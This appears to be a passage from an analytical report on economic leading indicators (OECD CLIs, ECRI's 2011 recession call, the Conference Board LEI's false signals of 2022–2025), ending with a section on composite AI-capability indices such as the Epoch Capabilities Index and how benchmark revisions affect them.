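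OECD staff explain in the European Union and United Nations handbook that the OECD targets growth cycles because governments use interest rates and budgets to dampen swings around the trend, so they need to know where the economy stands relative to it. This target also changes what counts as a false signal. Some of the LEI's false signals came before slowdowns, so they might count as successes against a growth-cycle target. That defense of the LEI came after the event. The OECD's approach is fairer because it named slowdowns as its target in advance, but it requires estimating a trend that nobody can observe.

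### How the OECD builds an index

The OECD compiles a composite leading indicator (CLI) for each country from components chosen for that country. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) sorts the candidate series into four types: series that measure early stages of production, such as orders; series that respond quickly, such as hours worked; series that reflect expectations, such as share prices; and "prime movers", such as the money supply. The OECD tries to include all four. It wants an economic reason for each series to lead the business cycle, and it prefers broad monthly series with long histories and small revisions.

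The OECD then compares each candidate's turning points with those of a reference series, which was industrial production until March 2012 and has been GDP since. It checks the length and consistency of the lead, the correlation with the reference cycle, and any missed or extra cycles. It then tries various combinations of the promising candidates and keeps the one with the best score. It repeats the review every two to five years, and each change of components changes the index's past values, as with the LEI.

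Before combining the components, the OECD removes the trend from each one with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. For a series y, the filter finds the trend τ that minimizes

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λΣ(τₜ₊₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₋₁)²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. A larger λ gives a smoother trend. The OECD runs the filter twice, once with λ at about 133,108 to remove swings lasting longer than ten years and once with λ at 13.93 to remove those shorter than one year, which leaves the component's cycle.

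The OECD then normalizes each filtered series by subtracting its average, dividing by its mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the average) and adding 100. It gives all components equal weight, but dividing by the deviation weights them implicitly, much as the LEI's factors do. The LEI's factors depend mostly on how much a series jumps from month to month. The OECD has already smoothed away most of those jumps, so its implicit weights depend on the size of the slower cyclical swings.

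A CLI above 100 means that the OECD expects GDP to be above its trend in six to nine months. A reading of 110 is a stronger signal of this than a reading of 101, but it does not mean that GDP will be further above trend (OECD, 2020). When the handbook appeared, the data were typically two months old at publication, which left a lead of four to seven months.

### Why the latest readings change

The filter estimates the trend in any month from the data before and after it. The latest month has no later data, so its estimated trend changes as new months arrive. When λ is extremely large, the filter produces a straight line fitted by least squares, which gives a simple example of this effect. Suppose output rises steadily from 100 in year 1 to 108 in year 5 and then stays at 108. The table gives the estimated gap between output and trend.

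| Data available up to | Gap in year 5 | Gap in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.0 | – |
| Year 6 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Year 7 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Year 8 | +1.9 | +0.7 |

Adding the weak later years lowers the fitted trend line, so year 6 moves from below trend to above it even though the output figures are unchanged. Year 5, which at first looked ordinary, is now the peak of the cycle.

The OECD's filter allows the trend's slope to change over time, and the OECD adds short forecasts to the end of each series to make the trend estimate more stable. Revisions still occur every month, and the OECD says in its answers to users' questions that detrending and smoothing are the largest causes. In *Current Period Performance of OECD Composite Leading Indicators*, Nilsson and Guidetti examined 21 countries and found that revisions were frequent but mostly small, with no evidence of bias. Even a small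 revision can matter near a turning point, because it can change whether the index appears to have started falling.

The target also changes, because the OECD detrends GDP too. The handbook acknowledges that the economy's true position relative to trend becomes clear only several years later. But part of the problem comes from the choice of filter. *OECD Composite Leading Indicators for G7 Countries* reports that, as data came in, a different filter applied to the components of the existing CLIs tracked the cycle substantially better than the Hodrick–Prescott filter.

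Cullity and Banerji had already objected to detrending itself in *Procedures for Constructing Composite Indexes* (1996). They argued that trend and cycle influence each other, and that removing an estimated trend from each component shifts its turning points arbitrarily. They preferred to combine the components first and detrend the finished index if needed. ECRI, which Banerji co-founded, had adopted this procedure. Cullity and Banerji compared the two methods using the OECD's own components for the United States, so that only the calculation differed. The table shows average leads in months.

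| Calculation | Business-cycle peaks | Business-cycle troughs | Growth-cycle peaks | Growth-cycle troughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 16 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Conference Board | 11 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| ECRI (additive trend adjustment) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The OECD's index peaked an average of 16 months before recessions but only four months before growth-cycle peaks, mainly because growth slows before output falls. Differences in calculation alone changed the average lead before recessions from 7 months to 16. ECRI's version had the shortest of these leads but the most consistent timing at business-cycle turns, which makes a signal easier to act on. These figures are based on the OECD's old detrending method, which it replaced in late 2008. That method let analysts set turning points by hand, and different analysts could arrive at different trends.

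### The OECD's record

The CLIs gave early notice of the recession of 2007–2009. In September 2007, three months before the US peak, the index for the whole OECD area fell significantly and the OECD described a "moderating outlook" in its press release. By January 2008 the headline was "downswing". In May 2009, a month before the US trough, the OECD reported that the deterioration was easing. These dates come from releases issued at the time, so revisions cannot have improved them. However, "moderating outlook" could equally have described a mild slowdown, and the OECD staff who reviewed the episode for the handbook accept that the CLIs could not indicate how deep the crisis would be.

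A broader test gave less favorable results on lead time. Camacho and Palmieri's *Evaluating OECD's main economic indicators at anticipating recessions* compares the OECD's indicators for 41 countries with the state of each economy up to 20 months later. Its score is the probability that an indicator reads lower ahead of a random downturn month than ahead of a random expansion month. An indicator no better than chance would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

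The OECD's preferred version of the CLI had an average best score of 0.75 for growth cycles and 0.83 for recessions, the latter in 18 countries. On average, however, it did best at a horizon of zero months, when it should have done best at six to nine. Interest-rate spreads scored almost the same (0.72 and 0.82) and did best three months ahead for growth cycles and six months ahead for recessions. Camacho and Palmieri conclude that some single indicators outperform the composites. Their figures support this for the timing of spreads but hardly for accuracy. Short-term interest rates had the longest lead before growth-cycle downturns, at 17 months, but scored only 0.55.

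The CLI still carried some information further ahead. In every country, its preferred version did better than chance on growth cycles at more than 12 of the horizons tested. But its clearest signal probably won't come as early as half a year before a turn.

The OECD was still publishing the CLIs in 2026. Alphacast's copy of the data, *Monthly Composite Leading Indicators*, was updated on 8 July and ran to June 2026. Sudden shocks remain a weakness, as the OECD acknowledged after the 2020 pandemic, when so many series fell at once that the CLIs moved with the economy rather than ahead of it.

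### ECRI's recession call

ECRI grew out of the work of Geoffrey Moore, who had revised the NBER's early lists of indicators. ECRI's general procedure for building an index is public, as the 1996 comparison shows. But it does not publish a rule for calling a recession from its indexes, and outsiders know little about what goes into most of them.

By 2011 ECRI had a strong reputation. *This Economist is Forecasting a Recession, And He's Never Been Wrong* (Zeiler, 2011) reported that *The Economist* had judged all of ECRI's calls on recessions and recoveries to be right. ECRI's co-founder, Lakshman Achuthan, pointed out that it had not forecast a recession in 2010, when others had. That was a real success, because avoiding false signals depends largely on holding back when other forecasters are alarmed. But ECRI's record was short, because it was new in 1996 and only two US recessions had begun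 since then. Even two correct calls out of two are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 16%.

On 30 September 2011, Achuthan told CNNMoney (2011) that a recession had either just begun or was about to, and that there was "no turning back". Economists in the outlet's own survey that week put the chance of a recession within six months at one in three. In a radio interview the same day, reported in *U.S. Tipping Into Recession* (2011), he described "wildfire" among the leading indicators, with services, manufacturing and exports all plunging. The growth rate of ECRI's Weekly Leading Index, its best-known public series, stood at −8.1 in October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Recession ho!*

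ECRI went further in its written statement. The New American's *ECRI Announces New Recession Has Started* quotes ECRI as telling readers that policymakers could do nothing to prevent the recession. In another passage, which dagblog reproduced, ECRI predicted that unemployment, already above 9%, would go "much higher".

Unemployment instead fell over the year after the call, to an official rate of 7.8% in September 2012. Employers added about two million jobs over that year, and output grew by a little over 2% in 2012. The NBER has dated no US business-cycle peak between December 2007 and February 2020.

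ECRI did not withdraw the call when 2011 ended without a recession. In July 2012, the financial blog Credit Writedowns reviewed several of Achuthan's appearances and at first found no specific start date. A reader then sent in a video in which Achuthan said he expected the recession to start in the third or fourth quarter of 2011 (Credit Writedowns, *Where Achuthan does explicitly say the recession would begin*, 2012). The blog concluded that he had changed his story and that the call was a false alarm. According to a later Credit Writedowns headline, Achuthan said the country had already been in recession for three quarters of a year.

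A forecaster can defend such a position for a long time because the NBER announces peaks late, so a recession may have begun before anyone has confirmed it. That argument was reasonable in early 2012, but it got weaker with every month of rising employment, and it could not justify the prediction about unemployment.

### Whether an outsider can score them

An outsider can score a warning only if it specifies the event, the time horizon and the condition under which it counts as wrong. The table compares the OECD's indicators with ECRI's call on these three points and on the evidence available for checking them.

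| | OECD's CLIs | ECRI's 2011 call |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A turn in GDP relative to trend | A US recession |
| Who dates the event | The OECD, using its own filter | The NBER's committee |
| Horizon | Six to nine months | "Just begun" or imminent; late 2011 in one interview |
| When it counts as wrong | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Record of past signals | Monthly data as first published, since February 1999 | Interviews and public statements |
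| Method | Public | Largely private |

Anyone can repeat a real-time test using the OECD's archive, but they have to choose what counts as a signal. The OECD usually labels the first two months of a new pattern "tentative". Counting those months as warnings adds false signals, while waiting for confirmation takes up to two months from a short lead. The test also relies on turning points that the OECD dates itself and may later move.

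ECRI's call was easier to judge in one respect, because an independent committee dates US recessions. Outsiders could see that the call had failed, but because ECRI kept its method private, they could not tell whether the components, the weights or Achuthan's judgment was at fault. They also could not tell whether −8.1 on the weekly index should have been low enough to trigger a call, since ECRI had published no threshold.

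ECRI's certainty made its mistake worse in a way that a count of hits and misses doesn't show. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a recession and 0 for none. If "no turning back" is treated as a probability of 100%, ECRI's error is 1, while the error for the economists who said one in three is 0.11. Had the recession come, the errors would have been 0 and 0.44. On this score, a forecaster who is certain of a recession does better than one who always says one in three only if recessions follow more than two-thirds of the calls.

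ECRI could have made its warning easy to score without disclosing anything about its indexes. It could have said that a US recession would begin by December 2011, and that the call would count as wrong if, by the end of 2013, the NBER had not dated a peak to the second half of 2011. The two-year wait covers the NBER committee's longest delay so far. ECRI could also have given a figure and a date for the rise in unemployment, which could be checked sooner.

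## The false recession signal of 2022–2023

In December 2022, the Conference Board forecast a US recession that did not come, as ECRI had in 2011. But the Conference Board had published its rule for reading the index and restated its forecast roughly every month, so readers can trace the mistake in detail.

### The forecast and its postponements

The LEI peaked around the start of 2022, though the exact month depends on the version of the data. In December 2022, The Conference Board (2022) put the peak in February 2022. Yardeni (2024), in *Leading Indicator Still Misleading*, dated the decline from December 2021. By his count, the index fell for the 23rd month in a row in January 2024, one month short of the record set between April 2007 and March 2009. That run would have begun in March 2022. But in May 2023, The Conference Board (2023) counted 13 declines in a row through April, which would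 put the start in April 2022.

The warnings grew stronger over 2022. In July, The Conference Board (2022) reported a fourth straight decline and said the risk of recession was growing. By then, the old three-month rule of thumb had already given a signal. On 7 December, Ozyildirim (2022) forecast in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* that a recession would begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. Two weeks later, the Conference Board expected it to start around the beginning of 2023 and last until mid-year.

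The Conference Board then kept pushing back the expected start of the recession. In January 2023, The Conference Board (2023) thought activity would shrink in the coming quarters and pick up again in the last quarter of the year. In March, The Conference Board (2023) still expected a recession "in the near term". By May it forecast a contraction starting in the second quarter, and by September it forecast a "brief but mild contraction" at some point ahead, according to The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023). In January 2024, The Conference Board (2024) predicted GDP would fall in the second and third quarters of that year. Over 13 months, the expected start had moved about 15 months later, so the forecast recession was slightly further away than when first predicted.

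On 20 February 2024, The Conference Board (2024) announced that the index no longer signaled a recession and that the organization had stopped forecasting one for 2024. It still expected growth to slow to almost zero in the second and third quarters.

Meanwhile, the economy grew. The table compares the LEI with the CEI over the two years of the LEI's decline. The 2022 figures come from the February 2023 release and the 2023 figures from the January 2024 release.

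| Six months to | Change in the LEI | Change in the CEI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | −2.3% | +0.4% |
| December 2022 | −3.8% | +1.1% |
| June 2023 | −4.3% | +0.8% |
| December 2023 | −2.9% | +1.1% |

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2023, when the May forecast had predicted a contraction would start. The Conference Board itself reported a 4.9% growth rate for the third quarter. All four components of the CEI, including payroll employment, rose over the second half of the year.

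Economic activity peaks just before a recession, so the CEI is usually still rising when a leading index correctly predicts one. A rising CEI was therefore weak evidence against the forecast in December 2022, and it became strong evidence only as the predicted starting dates passed.

The signal also counts as false under a generous cut-off that allows twelve months after the last warning for a recession to begin. The rule described below gave its last warning of this episode on the data for December 2023, so the economy had until December 2024 to reach a peak. The NBER has dated no peak since February 2020. Its longest delay in announcing a date so far is 21 months, and more time than that has passed since the end of 2024.

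### The rule behind the warning

The Conference Board reads the LEI with what it calls the 3Ds rule, after the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline. The rule has two conditions, and both must hold in the same month:

- The LEI's growth over the past six months is below a threshold, which covers duration and depth together.
- The six-month diffusion index is below 50, which means that more components have weakened than improved.

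From 2022 to 2024, the notes to the releases described the threshold as a decline "over the most recent six months". Read literally, this cannot be right. The LEI fell by 3.7% in the six months to November 2022, which is less than the threshold of 4.0% in the same release, yet the Conference Board reported that the signal was on. The threshold must have been an annual rate, as the releases of 2025 state. A six-month change g becomes an annual rate through

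annual rate = (1 + g)² − 1

For November 2022 this gives 0.963² − 1, or about −7.3%, far past the threshold. The table below applies the formula to five releases.

| Release | Six-month change | Annual rate | Threshold | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | −3.7% | −7.3% | −4.0% | On |
| September 2023 | −3.8% | −7.5% | −4.2% | On |
| February 2024 | −3.0% | −5.9% | −4.4% | Off |
| July 2025 | −2.8% | −5.5% | −4.1% | On |
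| December 2025 | −2.1% | −4.2% | −4.3% | Off |

The threshold has moved several times. The Conference Board describes it as a median, apparently taken from the index's history, so revisions to that history could move it. The diffusion condition has also changed. In 2022 the diffusion index had to be below 50, but The Conference Board (2025) required it to be "at or below 50", which makes a signal easier to trigger. With ten components, a reading of exactly 50 is common enough for this change to matter.

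Yardeni accused the Conference Board of changing its rule in February 2024 to avoid admitting that the index had been misleading. He said that the test had been three consecutive declines until then, and that the Conference Board now counted how many components were falling. The charge is mostly unfair, because the 2001 handbook already considered both the depth of a decline and how widely it had spread across the components. The Conference Board also set out both conditions in its December 2022 release, when it was still forecasting a recession.

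He was right, though, that the withdrawal did not reflect a recovery in the index. The LEI fell by 2.9% in the six months to December 2023 and by 3.0% in the six months to January 2024. The signal ended because the number of components that improved rose from four to six between the two periods.

The signal was never especially broad. The six-month diffusion index for December 2022 was 40. One more improving component would have raised it to 50 and canceled the warning under the rule at the time, even though the LEI was falling at an annual rate of more than 7%.

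### The correction of February 2023

On 23 January 2023, the Conference Board reported that the LEI had fallen by 4.2% between June and December 2022. Nine days later, it revised the fall to 3.8%, and the declines for November and December from 1.1% and 1.0% to 0.8% each.

The Conference Board (2023) attributed the changes to a "technical error" and to newer data, but did not say what the error was. It updated four components: unemployment claims, the ISM index, capital goods orders and consumer expectations. It also changed the seasonal adjustment of unemployment claims for January 2017 to December 2022. Seasonal adjustment removes changes that recur at the same time every year, such as layoffs after the holidays.

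The figures suggest that this last change was a large part of the correction. In the first version, the LEI fell by 1.9% in the first half of the year covered and by 4.2% in the second. In the corrected version it fell by 2.3% and 3.8%. Both pairs give a decline of 6.0% from December 2021 to December 2022:

- first version: 0.981 × 0.958 ≈ 0.940
- corrected version: 0.977 × 0.962 ≈ 0.940

The correction moved part of the decline from the second half of the year to the first and left the total almost unchanged. A new seasonal adjustment would have this effect because it redistributes movements within a year. New data on orders or expectations could have produced the same pattern only by coincidence.

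The correction did not remove the recession signal. At an annual rate, the six-month decline went from about 8.2% to 7.5%, and The Conference Board (2023) continued to report a signal, now of a recession "within the next 12 months". But a reader who took the printed threshold of 4.0% literally would have seen the index cross it in January and move back in February. The correction also lowered the CEI's six-month growth from 1.4% to 1.1%, so it weakened both the recession warning and the main evidence against it.

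It was the second such mistake in about a year. In *Conference Board Leading Economic Index January 2022 Technical Notes* (2022), the Conference Board acknowledged that another technical error had kept an announced change to the Leading Credit Index out of the January 2022 release.

### What pulled the index down

Different components drove the decline at different times. The table shows which way the main ones moved the index, based on the Conference Board's comments on each month and, for July 2022, on Haver Analytics' *U.S. Index of Leading Indicators Fell Again in July*. A dash means the comments did not single out the component.

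| Component | June–July 2022 | January 2023 | August 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Lowered it (largest drag in July) | Lowered it | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| New orders | Lowered it | Lowered it | Lowered it | ISM index lowered it, the other two raised it |
| Yield spread | Raised it (largest support in July) | Lowered it | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| Leading Credit Index | – | Lowered it | Lowered it | Raised it |
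| Stock prices | Lowered it | Raised it | – | Raised it |
| Unemployment claims and factory hours | Lowered it | Raised it | – | Claims raised it, hours lowered it |

Building permits, the remaining component, were weak in late 2022 but were adding to the index by December 2023.

Only consumer expectations and new orders pulled the index down throughout the period. Stock prices fell in the first half of 2022 and then mostly supported the index. The labor market series weakened in 2022 but were raising the index again by January 2023. By the end of 2023, six of the ten components were raising the index, but the other four still outweighed them.

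The trend adjustment also contributed to the decline. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Leading Economic Indicators Ease in December* (2024) reports that the LEI fell 6.4% in 2022 and 7.1% in 2023, or 13.0% over the two years. The trend adjustment in the same release was −0.0858 percentage points a month, or about 2 points over 24 months, so roughly 15% of the decline did not come from any component. In December 2023, the adjustment accounted for almost all of the fall, which the Conference Board first reported as 0.1%. Without it, the long run of consecutive declines might have ended that month.

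### Too much weight on goods?

The most common criticism is that the LEI focuses on manufacturing in an economy that mostly produces services. Business Insider's *One of the most commonly cited recession indicators that's been flashing red* (2024) reported this view from Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm. By the firm's count, five of the ten components relate to goods and three to finance, and only unemployment claims capture services, which make up about 85% of the economy. Yardeni also wanted more weight on services.

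If this explanation is right, goods production should have been weak while the rest of the economy grew. That fits late 2022 well. Industrial production fell for three straight months through December, and it was the only component lowering the CEI in November and December. The goods series in the LEI reflected a real problem, but it stayed mostly within the goods sector.

It fits 2023 less well. In August 2023, weak orders were still lowering the LEI, but all four components of the CEI were rising. Industrial production was one of the two strongest, so by then the orders data were a poor guide even to factory output.

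More weight on services would not have fixed the problem with consumer expectations either. Business Insider lists them among the goods-related components, but the LEI's measure covers expectations for the economy and business conditions in general. The index tilts toward goods because production and orders usually swing more over the business cycle than services do. An index with more weight on services might have avoided this false signal, but it might also have been slower to respond to a recession that started in factories.

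### The yield curve and the surveys

The LEI's own yield spread cannot have started the index's decline, although many commentators blamed the inverted yield curve. The spread was the largest positive contributor in July 2022 and had almost no effect in November. In February 2023, The Conference Board (2023) reported that the spread's contribution had turned negative only in the last two months. The index had already lost 5% by November 2022, according to Nationwide, an insurer and asset manager. The Conference Board made its recession forecast before an inversion had lowered the index.

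An inversion helps explain why the decline lasted, because a negative spread lowers the index every month even if the spread gets no worse. But it accounts for only part of the decline. With the factor of 0.1257 in force from January 2024, a spread of −1 percentage point throughout 2023 would have lowered the index by about 1.5%, and a spread of −2 points by about 3%, whereas the index fell by 7.1%.

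The two surveys, on consumer expectations and factory orders, probably mattered more. Nationwide attributed much of the gap between the LEI and GDP in 2023 to weak sentiment. Households can be gloomy and still spend. GDP grew rapidly in the third quarter, which would be hard to explain if they had cut their spending as their answers implied.

Like the spread, the surveys enter the index as levels, which made their effect larger. Suppose that both had stayed one standard deviation below their averages throughout 2023. With the 2024 factors, they would have subtracted

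12 × (0.1575 + 0.1669) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

If the spread had also been −1 point, the trend-adjusted index would have fallen more than 6% over the year without any component getting worse. These readings are hypothetical, but they show that persistently low levels could account for most of the actual decline.

The data for December 2023 support this explanation. The four components that lowered the index were, from largest drag to smallest, the ISM index, the yield spread, consumer expectations and factory hours. The first three enter as levels. Ned Davis Research noted that orders, permits and consumer expectations had all been rising for some months, though from depressed readings. A component that enters as a change raises the index as soon as it starts to recover, while one that enters as a level keeps lowering the index until it returns to its average.

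This treatment also gave less weight to the strongest evidence against a recession. Unemployment claims enter the index as a change, so when claims fall to a low level and stay there, they add nothing to it, even though the labor market is healthy. In 2023, weak sentiment therefore lowered the index repeatedly, while the strong job market raised it mostly when claims fell further.

### The pandemic and government spending

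Ned Davis Research also suggested that the pandemic may have distorted the LEI. Households bought unusual amounts of goods while services were closed, then later returned to services. Orders for goods could then fall far from their inflated level without a drop in total spending. This explains why the goods sector diverged from the rest of the economy in 2022 in a way that would be rare in an ordinary cycle.

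In May 2023, before the outcome was clear, a guest column in Charleston Business (2023) raised the possibility that economists were misreading indicators that had all been distorted since the spring of 2020. The revised seasonal adjustment of unemployment claims gives this idea a little support, because it covers the wild swings of 2020, which make ordinary seasonal patterns hard to estimate.

Blaming the pandemic for the index's failure is convenient because it implies that the index doesn't need fixing. Ned Davis Research expected the LEI to be useful again in a more normal cycle. If that was right, the false signals should have stopped as the pandemic's distortions faded, but the 2025 signal, described below, suggests that they didn't.

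Government support for households and firms may also have kept the economy growing when private conditions pointed to a recession. None of the LEI's ten components measures government spending or taxes, so the index could have missed this effect entirely. But direct payments to households cannot be the main reason the CEI rose, because the CEI uses personal income less transfer payments, and this was one of its strongest components in August 2023 and January 2024. Government money could still have supported growth indirectly, through savings households had built up earlier or subsidies that led firms to build and hire. The composites cannot separate those effects from ordinary private growth.

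In the best-supported account, the index began to decline because of real weakness in goods production and falling share prices, although the pandemic had probably made the goods figures overstate that weakness. Low survey readings and the inverted yield curve then prolonged the decline for at least a year while the economy recovered.

### The Conference Board's explanation and the case for the warning

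In January 2023, the Conference Board acknowledged that the CEI had not weakened like the LEI, and said this was because employment and personal income remained robust. A year later, it attributed the LEI's continuing decline to weak manufacturing, high interest rates and low consumer confidence. When it withdrew the recession signal, it cited the six components that had improved. These statements explain why the index fell and why the rule stopped signaling a recession, but not why no recession occurred.

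Interest rate cuts do not seem to explain why the recession signaled by the LEI did not arrive, although Filardo had suggested that a central bank can avert a recession by seeing the warning and cutting rates in time. The Conference Board attributed much of the weakness in 2022 to the Federal Reserve raising rates, and it still listed high interest rates among the causes of the LEI's decline in January 2024. A defender of the index could still argue that the danger was real and that some other policy or luck averted it.

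The case for luck is better. Several US banks ran into serious trouble in March 2023, and the Conference Board said this could damage the outlook if it persisted. A wider banking crisis might well have caused a recession. But the Conference Board had made its forecast three months earlier, and it noted that the LEI's data did not yet reflect the banking turmoil. A recession caused by bank failures would have counted as a success for the LEI, even though the index had been falling for other reasons.

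The Conference Board mostly wrote that a recession was likely or would begin, and it repeated the forecast for over a year. If it had instead given a probability of 60% or 70%, the absence of a recession would not have refuted the forecast. Each month of growth should have lowered its confidence that the same decline in the index would still be followed by a recession.

The false signals of 1966 and 1995 at least came before some weakening of growth. This time, the CEI grew by only 0.4% in the first half of 2022, when the LEI had barely started to fall, and then faster in each of the next three half-years. The LEI therefore started falling while growth was slow, and its long fall afterwards gave no useful warning of slower growth.

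### How independent the other warnings were

The forecast seemed more reliable than it was because so many others agreed with it. According to the column in Charleston Business, the Federal Reserve and many private economists, as well as the Conference Board, expected a recession in the second half of 2023. The yield curve, which had a long record as an indicator, also signaled a recession. In the summer of 2022, Haver Analytics had described the LEI as a very accurate indicator of recessions over the past 60 years.

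These sources overlapped heavily. The LEI includes the yield spread, and some forecasters presumably relied on one or the other. The rapid rise in interest rates also drove most of the evidence. Rising rates narrow the yield spread, tighten credit and tend to depress share prices and home building. If the economy coped with higher rates better than in the past, all these indicators would be wrong together.

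Treating related warnings as independent can greatly overstate the probability of a recession. Suppose the chance of a recession in the coming year is 15% before anyone looks at the indicators, and each of three warnings is three times as likely when a recession is coming as when it is not. The odds before the warnings are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. If the warnings are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability of recession rises to 83%. If all three reflect the same rise in interest rates, so that the second and third add no information, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability rises to 35%.

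The LEI's components carried some separate information in 2022, since factory orders and consumer surveys do not simply reflect interest rates. But a forecaster who treated the LEI, the yield curve and the consensus forecast as three independent pieces of evidence would have been far too confident.

The index's history also made it easy to wrongly predict a recession. Business Insider wrote that the LEI had never fallen so far for so long without a recession. Nationwide calculated that recessions since 1960 had started an average of about three months after the LEI had fallen by 5%, which would have put the start of the next one in early 2023. Such claims rest on fewer than ten recessions, and several revisions to the index had improved its record on past recessions.

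### The signal of 2025 and the latest readings

The 3Ds rule gave another recession signal in 2025. According to *Conference Board Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025), a large downward revision to the April figure and a further decline in May triggered the signal. By July it had lasted three months, April to June. The LEI fell 2.8% over the first half of the year, again dragged down mainly by consumer expectations and manufacturing orders.

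This time the Conference Board did not forecast a recession, even though its own rule signaled one. It expected growth to slow to 1.6% for the year, partly because of tariffs. Its releases still said that such a signal meant a recession was "likely imminent or underway".

The Conference Board was almost certainly right to overrule its rule's recession signal. Real GDP grew at a rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, and the NBER has not dated a peak. The committee could still date one to that year or early 2026, but activity has continued to grow since then. Anyone who followed the published rule without the Conference Board's judgment got a second false signal within three years. Once a publisher overrules its own rule, outsiders have to score its judgment instead, which is harder because nobody can apply that judgment to past data.

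This second warning probably ended only because the threshold for the signal changed. By August, only stock prices and the Leading Credit Index had supported the LEI over the previous six months, according to The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index August 2025* (2025). In the six months to September, the LEI fell by 2.1%, or about 4.2% at an annual rate. The Conference Board (2025) reported that this did not trigger the signal because the threshold was now −4.3%. With the −4.1% threshold it had used in July, the decline would probably have triggered the signal. There was no benchmark revision between the two releases, and the later release did not explain the change.

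The weakness then faded slowly. The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index June 2026* (2026) reported that the LEI fell by 0.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.1% in the second half of 2025. Consumer expectations remained the main drag. According to RISMedia's figures, they lowered the index by 0.29 percentage points in September 2026, while no other component lowered it by more than 0.02. If their factor is still near 0.16, expectations were almost two standard deviations below their average. A reading that low would lower the index by about 3.5% over a year if it lasted, even if nothing else in the economy changed.

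The LEI fell by 0.3% to 99.3 in October 2026, the latest reading. RTTNews (2026) reported that economists had expected no change, and that the index was still 0.1% higher than in April. The 3Ds rule gives no recession signal, whatever the diffusion index shows, because the six-month growth rate is positive. According to Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026), the Conference Board forecast growth of 2.3% for 2026 and 2.1% for 2027, with investment replacing household demand as the main support.

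The data on current activity are mostly reassuring. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) puts third-quarter real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.2%, after an upward revision of 0.9 points. However, the labor market has been weaker than output, and an annual revision lowered estimated growth in industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 points. Real consumer spending was flat over the last two reported months. The pessimism in the surveys may therefore be better justified now than in 2023, when it had little connection with spending.

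## Composite indices of AI progress that already exist

Several organizations now publish a single number to track AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, each combine scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic estimates how much of its own research its Claude models carry out. All three indices mainly describe the present, as the CEI does for the economy.

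### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few AI models are tested on the same benchmarks. A benchmark reveals little about models that get almost every question wrong or almost every question right. Many benchmarks saturate within months, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum, and testers then move on to harder ones. A simple average of the available scores would favor models tested on easy benchmarks.

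Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

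A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

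The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose, for example, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and that it and a harder benchmark both have a slope of 2.

- An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.5.
- A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 1.5. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 2.5.
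- The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 2.5.

The newest model is two units ahead of the old one, but this comparison depends entirely on the model that took both tests. If that model had scored 97% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, the capability estimates for it and the newest model would both have been about 0.27 higher. An increase from 50% to 52% would have raised them by only 0.04. A nearly saturated benchmark is therefore a weak link, because a few badly written questions can shift the estimates for every model compared through it. The real index has many more links, so it is less sensitive to any one score.

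On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, the later o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI continuously applies the method to new results but reports the ECI on a different scale, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

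A unit of capability has no meaning by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing it with the gaps between familiar models. A year's progress is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also relate capability to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and their formula implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. Like the yield spread and the LEI, the two measures overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

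### Uncertainty and revisions in the ECI

The ten best models in the paper are within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the average rate, so small errors can change their order. The paper's error bars show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. They do not give the probability that the true value lies within them.

Adding new results can also change the scores of old models. A model's estimated capability depends on the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks it was tested on, which in turn depends on how later models perform. Ho and colleagues think their estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. If later results lower those estimates, the estimated capabilities of models tested on those benchmarks will tend to fall too. As with the LEI's benchmark revisions,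 two figures can be safely compared only if they come from the same edition.

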